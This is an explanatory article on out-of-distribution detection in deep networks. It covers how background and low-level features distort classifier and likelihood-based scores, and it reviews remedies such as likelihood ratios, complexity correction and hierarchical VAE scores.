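# How low-level and background features distort out-of-distribution detection in deep networks

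## What an out-of-distribution score measures and how background enters it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, often with high confidence, so a system that acts on its answers needs a separate signal for inputs that the training data didn't cover. In medicine, for example, a classifier of known bacteria would assign every sequence from an unknown bacterium to a known class. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related tasks,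 and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat them together with OOD detection because their methods overlap even where their test protocols differ.

Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, and nearly all the landbirds in its training set appear against forest. It is then shown a fox in a similar forest and a woodpecker in a car park. The training set contains many woodpeckers but no car parks. If the goal is to reject unknown animals, the fox should be rejected and the woodpecker accepted. A detector that scores images by their background would accept the fox and reject the woodpecker.

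The detector bases its decision on a single number, the OOD score $S(x)$. Here, a high score indicates that the input $x$ is like the training data. The detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Researchers usually set the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID data, so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Anything that changes the score can therefore change the decision, even if it has nothing to do with the animal.

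### From pixels to the penultimate layer

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from the numbers produced by the layer before it. In a convolutional image network, a feature in an early layer depends on a small patch of pixels and responds to an edge, a colour or a texture. Later layers combine these features over increasingly large patches, so a late feature may respond to a wing or a whole head. Early features are low-level and late ones are high-level, though the change is gradual.

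The output of the last convolutional layer still has a spatial layout. In ResNet-50, a common image network, it is a grid (7 by 7 cells for an input of standard size) with 2,048 features in each cell. The network then averages each feature over all the cells, a step called global average pooling. This gives the penultimate layer, a single vector $\phi(x)$ of 2,048 numbers for the image. A final linear layer turns this vector into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$ for class $k$, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

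Pooling gives the background much of its weight because it averages all cells equally. If the fox covers five of the 49 cells, the other 44 hold forest. Pooling only the features around the animal helps only partly. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) pooled features only inside the box that an object detector draws around each object. They point out that the surroundings still affect these features, because a late feature's receptive field, the region of pixels that can influence it, extends beyond the box.

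### The scores

The oldest of the common scores needs only the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as an OOD score after observing that it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified ID inputs. They also noted its limits as a measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a predicted-class probability of 91%.

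The energy score keeps something that the softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined the energy of an input as the negative of the expression below, so the score is the negative energy (with the temperature, a scaling constant, set to one):

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

If a network gives one picture logits of 9 and 2 and another logits of 5 and −2, the gap is seven in both cases, so both pictures have a maximum softmax probability of 0.999. Their energy scores, however, are 9.0 and 5.0. Liu and colleagues show a real example from a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN dataset had softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The level of the logits doesn't depend only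 on the evidence in the input, though. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes get systematically larger logits on ID data even when the evidence for the particular input is no stronger. If "landbird" were such a class, everything that resembled a landbird would get a slightly inflated energy score.

Distance scores go back a step, to the penultimate layer. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measure how far the new picture lies from its $k$-th closest training picture, $z_{(k)}$:

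$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. The fox image scores low only if it is far from its fiftieth-nearest neighbour in the training set. The training set contains many forest images, so a forest background may keep that distance small.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training set instead of storing it. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features scatter around their class means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

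$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The distance can be written as a sum over the directions in feature space along which the training data vary independently of one another. Each direction contributes the squared deviation from the class mean divided by the training variance in that direction, so a small deviation where training pictures hardly vary can outweigh a large one where they vary a lot. Neither distance formula distinguishes directions that concern the animal from those that concern the trees.

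A model likelihood needs no classifier at all. A generative model learns, without labels, to assign a probability to an entire input. An autoregressive model does so piece by piece, predicting each element $x_d$ (a pixel value, a word, a base in a genome) from those before it:

$$S_{\text{lik}}(x) = \log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d})$$

Models that score images by likelihood sometimes assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones, even though low likelihood should indicate that an image is unlike the training data. Every pixel contributes a term to the log-likelihood, so in a picture of a fox where most pixels are leaves, most of the terms come from the background.

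### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on OOD detection commonly use two measures of a detector's quality. Suppose twenty ID photographs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD photographs score 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 15.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 20 ID and 5 OOD photographs here form 100 pairs. All 20 ID photographs score higher than the lowest-scoring OOD photograph, and 19, 16, 12 and 5 of them score higher than the other four. The ID photograph therefore scores higher in 72 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 72%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score reached 95% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as OOD data.

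FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, so lower is better. A threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID photographs and three of the five OOD photographs, giving an FPR95 of 60%. If the OOD photograph scoring 4.5 dropped to 1.8, FPR95 would fall to 40%, while AUROC would rise only slightly, to 75%. AUROC changes less because it averages over the whole ranking, while FPR95 depends on the scores around a single threshold near the bottom of the ID range.

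Neither measure identifies why ID and OOD scores separate. In the usual benchmark for object detectors, the ID and OOD images come from different datasets, with different scenes and photographic styles, so a score can separate the two sets without depending on the objects. In their 2026 work on detection boxes, Lee and colleagues propose checking this directly by computing the score on boxes that contain no object and comparing those from ID images with those from OOD images. If the score depends only on objects, the AUROC of that comparison is 50%, so a value above or below 50% indicates that the background affects the score.

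### Low-level and background are different properties

Discussions of these failures often conflate low-level features with background. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), for instance, lists colour, texture and background together as examples of spurious attributes, meaning properties that accompany a class in most training pictures but are not cues to the class itself. A low-level feature is one that responds to local properties of the input, whereas the background is the part of the input that does not determine the class. Features at any level can therefore respond to the background or to the object.

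| | Driven by the animal | Driven by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level feature | Barred pattern on a feather | Green, leafy texture |
| High-level feature | Head with a long beak | Presence of a forest |

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) make the division by part explicit in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They model an image as a function of invariant features, which are essential to recognising the class, and environmental features, which merely accompany it. For birds, they list colour, a low-level property, as an invariant feature alongside the shape of beaks and claws. A detector that ignored colour and texture would discard evidence about the bird.

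Background features can also be fairly abstract. A network can compute "forest", for example, only after several layers. If forests help the network predict "landbird", training favors keeping that property through to the final layers. A score computed from a later layer may therefore still depend on the forest, even if it no longer depends on the texture of the leaves.

Ren and colleagues split any input into a background component $x_B$ and a semantic component $x_S$. In pictures, these are scenery and objects. In text, they are very frequent words, such as "the", and content words. In genomes, they are background sequence and characteristic motifs. If the two components are independent, the likelihood is the product $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$, and only the second factor is useful for detecting new classes. Which part counts as background depends on the labels. If a network classifies photographs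 by habitat, for example, a woodpecker is part of the background and the forest is the semantic component.

When many features vary with the same property, they are redundant, and a score that adds up features counts that property many times. Suppose ten features rise with the amount of green in a picture and one responds to the shape of the animal's muzzle. If two pictures differ by one unit in greenness and one unit in muzzle shape, greenness contributes ten to the squared Euclidean distance between them and muzzle shape contributes one. Mahalanobis distance partly corrects for this. It uses the covariance matrix to account for the ten features rising and falling together, so their joint movement counts roughly once. In practice, though, redundant features are never exact copies of each other. Their small disagreements form directions with very little variance in the training data. Dividing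 by that variance magnifies any unusual disagreement, such as one that the lighting in a car park might cause.

A direction is irrelevant when the OOD inputs in question do not differ from ID inputs along it. Redundancy does harm only when the repeated property is irrelevant. Ten features for muzzle shape, for example, would help detect foxes. For the fox in the forest, greenness is both redundant and irrelevant.

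### Three ways of failing

Sometimes the features do contain the information that would identify the fox as OOD, but irrelevant variation hides it. The training pictures range from dense forest to open heath, so their distances to the class mean already vary considerably, and the extra distance due to the muzzle is too small to stand out. The woodpecker's car park instead adds distance directly, which pushes the image towards rejection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call this the problem of irrelevant features. They attribute it to missing information, because the useful directions depend on which OOD inputs will appear, and the detector has only ID data for choosing them.

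The classifier's own decision can be a second source of failure. If it has learned to treat forest as evidence for "landbird", the fox gets a large landbird logit, and both the softmax and the energy score are high. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes high confidence on an OOD input that shares the misleading cue and low confidence on an ID input that lacks it. Ming and colleagues observed this reliance on background in a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. When they gave the network land and water scenes as OOD inputs, it classed 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. The network had to assign every scene to one of its two classes, but the proportions would not follow the scenery so closely if it made no use of the background.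 Because the classifier uses the forest to separate the classes, a remedy that discards only what does not help to separate them would leave the forest's influence in place.

The features may also have lost the information. Training rewards a network for telling its own classes apart, so the penultimate layer may not keep differences that don't help with that. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. If dogs and cats have the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart.

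That figure alone would not prove that information was lost, since a swamped score can also be near 50%. Li and colleagues support their reading with a plot in which the features of cats and dogs largely overlap. A sharper test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the fixed features, here using labelled examples of both ID and OOD inputs. If the probe succeeds where the score fails, the information is present but the score doesn't capture it well. If the probe also fails, the information is gone, or at least a linear rule can't recover it. Reliance on background needs another test, such as changing the scenery behind the same animal and checking whether the logits change. A detector can have more than one of these faults, possibly all three.

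### Which change the detector should catch

Treating the fox as the input to reject assumes that the goal is to detect semantic shift, the appearance of classes that were absent from training. The woodpecker in the car park is a case of covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs without a change in the relation between input and label. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should still be able to label them. Some benchmarks do the same, such as the "full-spectrum" setting in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which adds pictures of known classes in altered conditions to the ID set and penalizes detectors for rejecting them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) lets the conditions change for ID and OOD inputs at once, which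 amounts to telling woodpeckers from foxes when all of them are in the car park.

By contrast, an engineer who wants an alarm when a camera moves to a new site wants the woodpecker's picture to raise it, because the tarmac behind the bird is evidence of the move. Scores that are influenced by background are not necessarily good at detecting such changes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that scores computed from an already trained classifier, without labelled examples of the shift, perform close to chance on small covariate shifts.

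Background can help detection even for someone interested only in new classes. The same score that misses a fox in the forest might easily detect one in the car park. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. *COOkeD* defines near-OOD datasets as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as also differing markedly in appearance. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, exploit this difference in appearance. They train a classifier with one additional output for ID background, combine that output with an existing score, and report gains for four detection methods on datasets with varied backgrounds. Judging whether background helps or harms detection therefore requires deciding what should count as OOD. Researchers disagree about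 this, in part because "semantics" is itself hard to define rigorously, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) observes.

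## Experiments with generative models

Researchers first measured the problem clearly in generative models. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues, and separately Choi and colleagues, trained such models on one set of images and computed the likelihood of images from another. Ren and colleagues recount that Glow, an image model, assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers of SVHN than to photographs from CIFAR-10, even though it was trained only on CIFAR-10. The same reversal appears when a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, scores the handwritten digits of MNIST.

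Researchers usually compare likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) lists averages of 3.46 on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. For a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the averages are 2.96 on Fashion-MNIST clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits.

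The reversal depends on which dataset the model is trained on. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports an AUROC of 5.5% for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD data, which means that in nearly every pair of images, one from each dataset, the SVHN image got the higher likelihood. When the model was trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 was the OOD data, the AUROC was 99.1%. SVHN's house numbers therefore get high likelihood whether or not the model has trained on them, but unfamiliar images in general do not. Some explanations start from the entropy of the datasets or the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, but most of the experiments tested possible causes in the images and the models.

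### Subtracting the background

In 2019 Ren and colleagues proposed that the background component of an input dominates its likelihood. They had encountered the failure in genomics, when they trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one element at a time, on 250-base stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 62.6%. It depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of bases that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unknown bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it had none of the patterns characteristic of the known classes.

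Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model, on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its proportion of black pixels. They also mapped each pixel's contribution to the log-likelihood and found that the black background dominated the total for both clothing and digits.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose that, compared with a typical garment, an image of a digit gains 0.1 nat (the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms) on each of 700 background pixels, because plain black is easy to predict, and loses 0.5 nat on each of the 84 pixels that show the digit. It gains 70 nats from the background and loses 42 from the digit, so its total log-likelihood is 28 nats higher than the garment's, even though the model assigns a lower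 likelihood to the pixels that show the digit.

The remedy is a second model that captures only the background. Ren and colleagues gave it the same architecture and trained it on corrupted copies of the training data. They selected each position with a fixed probability, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and replaced its value with a random different one. This destroys objects and motifs but largely preserves the overall statistics. With $\theta$ for the original model and $\theta_0$ for the background model, the score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

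$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term on the right is about zero, leaving only the semantic term. In the invented example, the background model also gives the digit 70 nats for its black pixels. If it gives the two objects equal scores, the digit's score is 42 nats lower than the garment's after the subtraction.

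The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 9.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gain on genomes was smaller, from 62.6% to 75.5%. The known and unknown bacteria belong to intermingled branches of the same family tree, and Ren and colleagues found that detection improved with genetic distance from the known classes. Mahalanobis distance reached 94.2% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST but only 52.5% on the genomes.

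The findings on GC-content and black pixels are correlations, because neither experiment held the object fixed while changing the background. The success of the ratio supports the explanation, but other corrections might work equally well, and the ratio's settings were tuned on a separate collection of OOD data. Its performance also depends on the type of model. Havtorn and colleagues cite a later test in which the same ratio, computed with a variational autoencoder instead of PixelCNN++, reached only 26.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The idea of subtracting a background term is still used in relative Mahalanobis distance, which applies it to classifier features.

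### Complexity as the common factor

Later in 2019, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues offered a broader explanation in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. They computed the likelihoods of twelve datasets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three datasets of grey characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, below colourful photographs of traffic signs. This order suggested that simpler images receive higher likelihoods.

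To measure simplicity, they losslessly compressed each image and recorded the file size in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, file size and log-likelihood had correlations of −0.90 or stronger with all three compressors. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlations were between −0.75 and −0.78. File size alone also reproduced the failure on SVHN. As an OOD score, PNG file size had an AUROC of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.3% of Glow's likelihood, although PNG uses nothing learned from CIFAR-10.

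Serrà and colleagues also changed complexity directly. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size, and enlarged the result to the original dimensions. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, up to a single block that filled the image. The images contained no objects, so only low-level properties changed. However, averaging noise also pulls its colours towards mid-grey, so the experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of low contrast.

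Their score compensates for complexity by adding the compressed size $L(x)$ to the log-likelihood per dimension, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. With the sign arranged so that high means in-distribution, it is

$$S_{\text{comp}}(x) = L(x) + \frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x)$$

The score measures how many bits the trained model saves compared with a general-purpose compressor. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) reports that the compressor FLIF uses an average of 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for the house numbers in SVHN, while a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.12 and 2.13. The model therefore saves 1.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on SVHN, so CIFAR-10 gets the higher score, as expected, even though the model uses fewer bits for SVHN.

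With FLIF, the score raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. It helped much less, if at all, on photographs resembling the training data. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose only from 52.6% to 53.5% on CIFAR-100, a companion set with other classes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it fell from 64.2% to 58.9%. The AUROC also depended on the compressor. For Glow on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it was 99.7% with FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000. Havtorn and colleagues object that any choice of compressor builds in prior knowledge about the data.

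Rejecting likelihoods that were too high as well as those that were too low did not reliably detect out-of-distribution pictures when Serrà and colleagues tried it. They scored each picture by its distance from the average log-likelihood. With this score, Glow detected SVHN with an AUROC of 84.5%, but CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with only 45.8%.

Serrà and colleagues criticised the background model because it needs separate training and has two settings to choose, the rate of corruption and the strength of a penalty on large weights. It must also capture the background as accurately as the original model does, for every new kind of training data. If it fell short in the invented example, giving the digit only 0.03 nat for each black pixel, the subtraction would remove 21 nats instead of 70, and the digit would still lead by 7. Zhang and colleagues add that some pictures do not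 divide naturally into background and object, and that there is no principled reason to use random corruption to isolate the background.

### How a flow predicts pixels

Correlations with file size do not explain why a model assigns higher likelihood to simple pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues studied this question in normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow. A flow uses an invertible transformation to turn a picture into a vector of latent variables that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The likelihood of the picture is the Gaussian density of that vector, corrected for how much the transformation stretches or shrinks space.

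In the flows they studied, each step is a coupling layer. It leaves part of the picture, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, $x_{\text{change}}$:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the $s$ values, so training pushes them up. But a large scale also enlarges the output, which lowers its Gaussian density unless the shift nearly cancels the hidden pixels. To cancel them, the network must predict them accurately from the visible ones. If the prediction is off by 0.01, the layer can multiply the remainder by 100, which adds 4.6 nats to the log-likelihood, and still produce an output of 1. If the prediction is off by 0.5, the layer can multiply by only 2 for the same output, which adds 0.7 nats.

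Coupling layers often hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, usually of a similar colour. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST and found that it also filled in the hidden pixels of MNIST digits accurately. The scale values were especially large in plain areas. This connects the two earlier observations, since black backgrounds and simple pictures both contain many pixels that match their neighbours.

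Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the architecture to test the explanation. They first used masks that hid the top or bottom half of the image, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbour. The flow, trained on clothing, still predicted the hidden half of a digit nearly perfectly from its second layer on. It could not have learned from clothing how to infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could recover it. To hinder this, they rearranged the masks so that information had to pass through several layers before returning to the same region. With these masks, clothing had a higher average likelihood than digits, but in a flow trained on CelebA, faces still scored slightly below house numbers.

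Narrowing the prediction network produced similar results. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 values, too few to copy the picture. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. The ranking of faces against house numbers also improved, but house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods. Both changes limit the use of low-level features by making local prediction harder without altering the data. The results support a causal role for local prediction, though part of the failure remained in colour photographs.

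Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two clearly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure. The flow still gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the separation did not extend to other OOD data. Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that the training objective alone does not determine which images outside the training set get high likelihood. For any density that fits the training images, one can construct another that gives them the same values and also gives high density to any finite set of other images. The likelihood of those other images therefore depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

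In their last experiment, they trained a flow on high-level features instead of pixels. They extracted 1,792 features from each picture with EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC rose from 6.0% to 73.3% on SVHN and from 56.0% to 99.99% on CelebA. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the original pictures, so the smaller input probably doesn't explain the gain. But EfficientNet's features also carry information from labelled ImageNet photographs that the pixel flow never had, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing low-level features.

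### A model with local features only

Schirrmeister and colleagues suggested in 2020 that local features are common to all images and dominate the likelihood. To test how much of the likelihood these features could produce alone, Zhang and colleagues built an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from only the 24 preceding pixels in a window seven pixels wide. Its samples have plausible textures but no clear objects. The researchers compared it with a full PixelCNN, which can use every preceding pixel. The table gives the results in bits per dimension. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

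| Training set | Test set | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

The local model reproduces the whole reversal. It scores SVHN 1.12 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10, slightly more than the full model's 0.99. Context beyond the window contributes only 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and nothing on SVHN. Because the local model can use only local features, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation with file size. It shows that local features are sufficient to produce the failure, at least in this type of model.

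The small contribution from beyond the window is useful for detection. Zhang and colleagues treated the full likelihood as a product of a local and a non-local part and used the ratio of the full to the local likelihood as the score. The AUROC rose from 11.3% to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 60.2% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and from 7.4% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. The ratio resembles that of Ren and colleagues, but the local model uses intact images, and its window limits what it can represent. The window must stay small, because a local model with a very wide window would match the full model and the ratio would be constant.

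Because local features generalise, they are useful for lossless compression, where a model needs to give high likelihood to pictures of every kind. Zhang and colleagues trained their local model only on CIFAR-10 and used it as a compressor. It compressed SVHN to 2.13 bits per dimension, compared with 5.68 for PNG.

### Replacing the low-level latent variables

A hierarchical variational autoencoder (VAE) represents features at different levels in separate layers, so researchers can remove the lower-level ones directly. An encoder converts the image into layers of latent variables, from $z_1$, closest to the pixels, up to $z_L$. A decoder then predicts each lower layer from the one above, and finally the image from $z_1$. The exact likelihood is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on it, $\mathcal{L}(x)$.

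Havtorn and colleagues trained one generative model on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. The two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in later ones, so low-level features appeared to be largely interchangeable between datasets. The model trained on Fashion-MNIST could also reconstruct digits surprisingly well.

They then discarded the values that the encoder had computed from the picture for the lowest $k$ layers and sampled new ones from the prior, the distribution that the decoder predicts from the layers above. The reconstruction now depended on the picture only through its higher-level features, and reconstructed digits began to look like clothing. In a model trained on CelebA, replacing successive layers turned a pair of sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them, since most faces in the training set have neither.

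Replacing the lower layers gives a second bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\leq k}\mid z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p$ the decoder's, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the sampled latent variables. The score is the difference between the two bounds:

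$$\text{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A large difference means that the picture can't be reconstructed well without its own low-level details, which indicates an OOD input. The likelihood cancels in the subtraction, leaving only a comparison of distributions over the latent variables.

With all layers intact, the model trained on Fashion-MNIST needed an average of 0.420 bits per dimension for clothing and 0.317 for digits, the familiar reversal. With the lowest layer replaced, it needed 0.476 and 0.601. The replacement added 0.056 bits per dimension for clothing and 0.284 for digits. The AUROC was 26.8% with the ordinary bound, 59.3% with the lowest layer replaced, and 96.4% with the difference between the two bounds. It reached 98.4% when Havtorn and colleagues used 250 samples to estimate the likelihood more tightly.

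On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best result was 89.1%, from a larger model with ten latent layers. This result depends heavily on $k$. Replacing one layer of that model worsens the likelihood bound by an average of 5.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 4.27 on SVHN, so the difference between the bounds is larger for CIFAR-10 when it should be larger for SVHN. Replacing two layers worsens it by about 16 and 23 bits, which puts the datasets in the right order. Havtorn and colleagues reported the value of $k$ with the highest AUROC for each OOD dataset, a choice that requires OOD examples. They suggest that practical detectors compute the score at every $k$ and reject an input if any value is unusual for ID data. They also warn that the score would probably fail if the OOD inputs differed only in low-level statistics.

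The size of each latent layer affects detection as well. The bound adds up terms over all latent dimensions, and the lowest layers usually have the most, so the higher layers have little influence on the total. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of $b$ dimensions among $N$ layers when each layer is $r$ times the size of the one below:

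$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

With 224 dimensions and three layers, $r = 0.1$ gives layer sizes of 202, 20 and 2, while $r = 0.5$ gives 128, 64 and 32. At $r = 0.1$, reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images from the top layer alone were nearly uninformative, and they became more detailed as $r$ increased. Williamson and colleagues report that tuning $r$ improved detection across datasets, and that the best ratio for a given ID dataset held for different OOD datasets. They also prove that a best ratio exists, but the proof assumes a smooth relation between layer size and detection. The form of that relation is unknown, so finding the ratio takes experiments. Changing $r$ alters the capacity for low-level and high-level features together, so these experiments don't separate the contribution of each level.

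### Architecture and optimisation as the cause

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, disputed that OOD images lie inside the distribution of the training images. They found that a flat boundary in pixel space completely separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. CIFAR-10 and SVHN needed a curved boundary, but a network with three hidden units separated them with accuracies of 99.1% and 95.6%. They concluded that high OOD likelihood is "primarily an optimization problem", provided the model is flexible enough, and that the problem is most severe in models with convolutions and coupling layers.

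The log-likelihood of a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels, with a full covariance matrix, reached an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 86.5% on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Larger models often did worse. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, a flow without convolutions had an AUROC of 91.8% with 1.1 million parameters but 73.5% with 34.6 million, although the larger version assigned Fashion-MNIST a higher likelihood than the smaller one did. Another flow without convolutions, with 44.4 million parameters, performed at chance, so convolutions cannot be the only cause of poor detection.

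Just and Ghosal next re-expressed each picture along the principal directions of variation in the training set. This rotation loses no information, yet it raised the AUROC of the 44.4-million-parameter flow from 50% to 83%, which supports their view that optimisation matters. The same change lowered the AUROC of the 1.1-million-parameter flow from 91.8% to 84.3%. Keeping only the 100 of 784 directions with the most variation raised the larger flow's AUROC to 99.1%. They present this as a way to make training easier, but it also removes most of the fine detail from the pictures, so low-level features could explain the result equally well.

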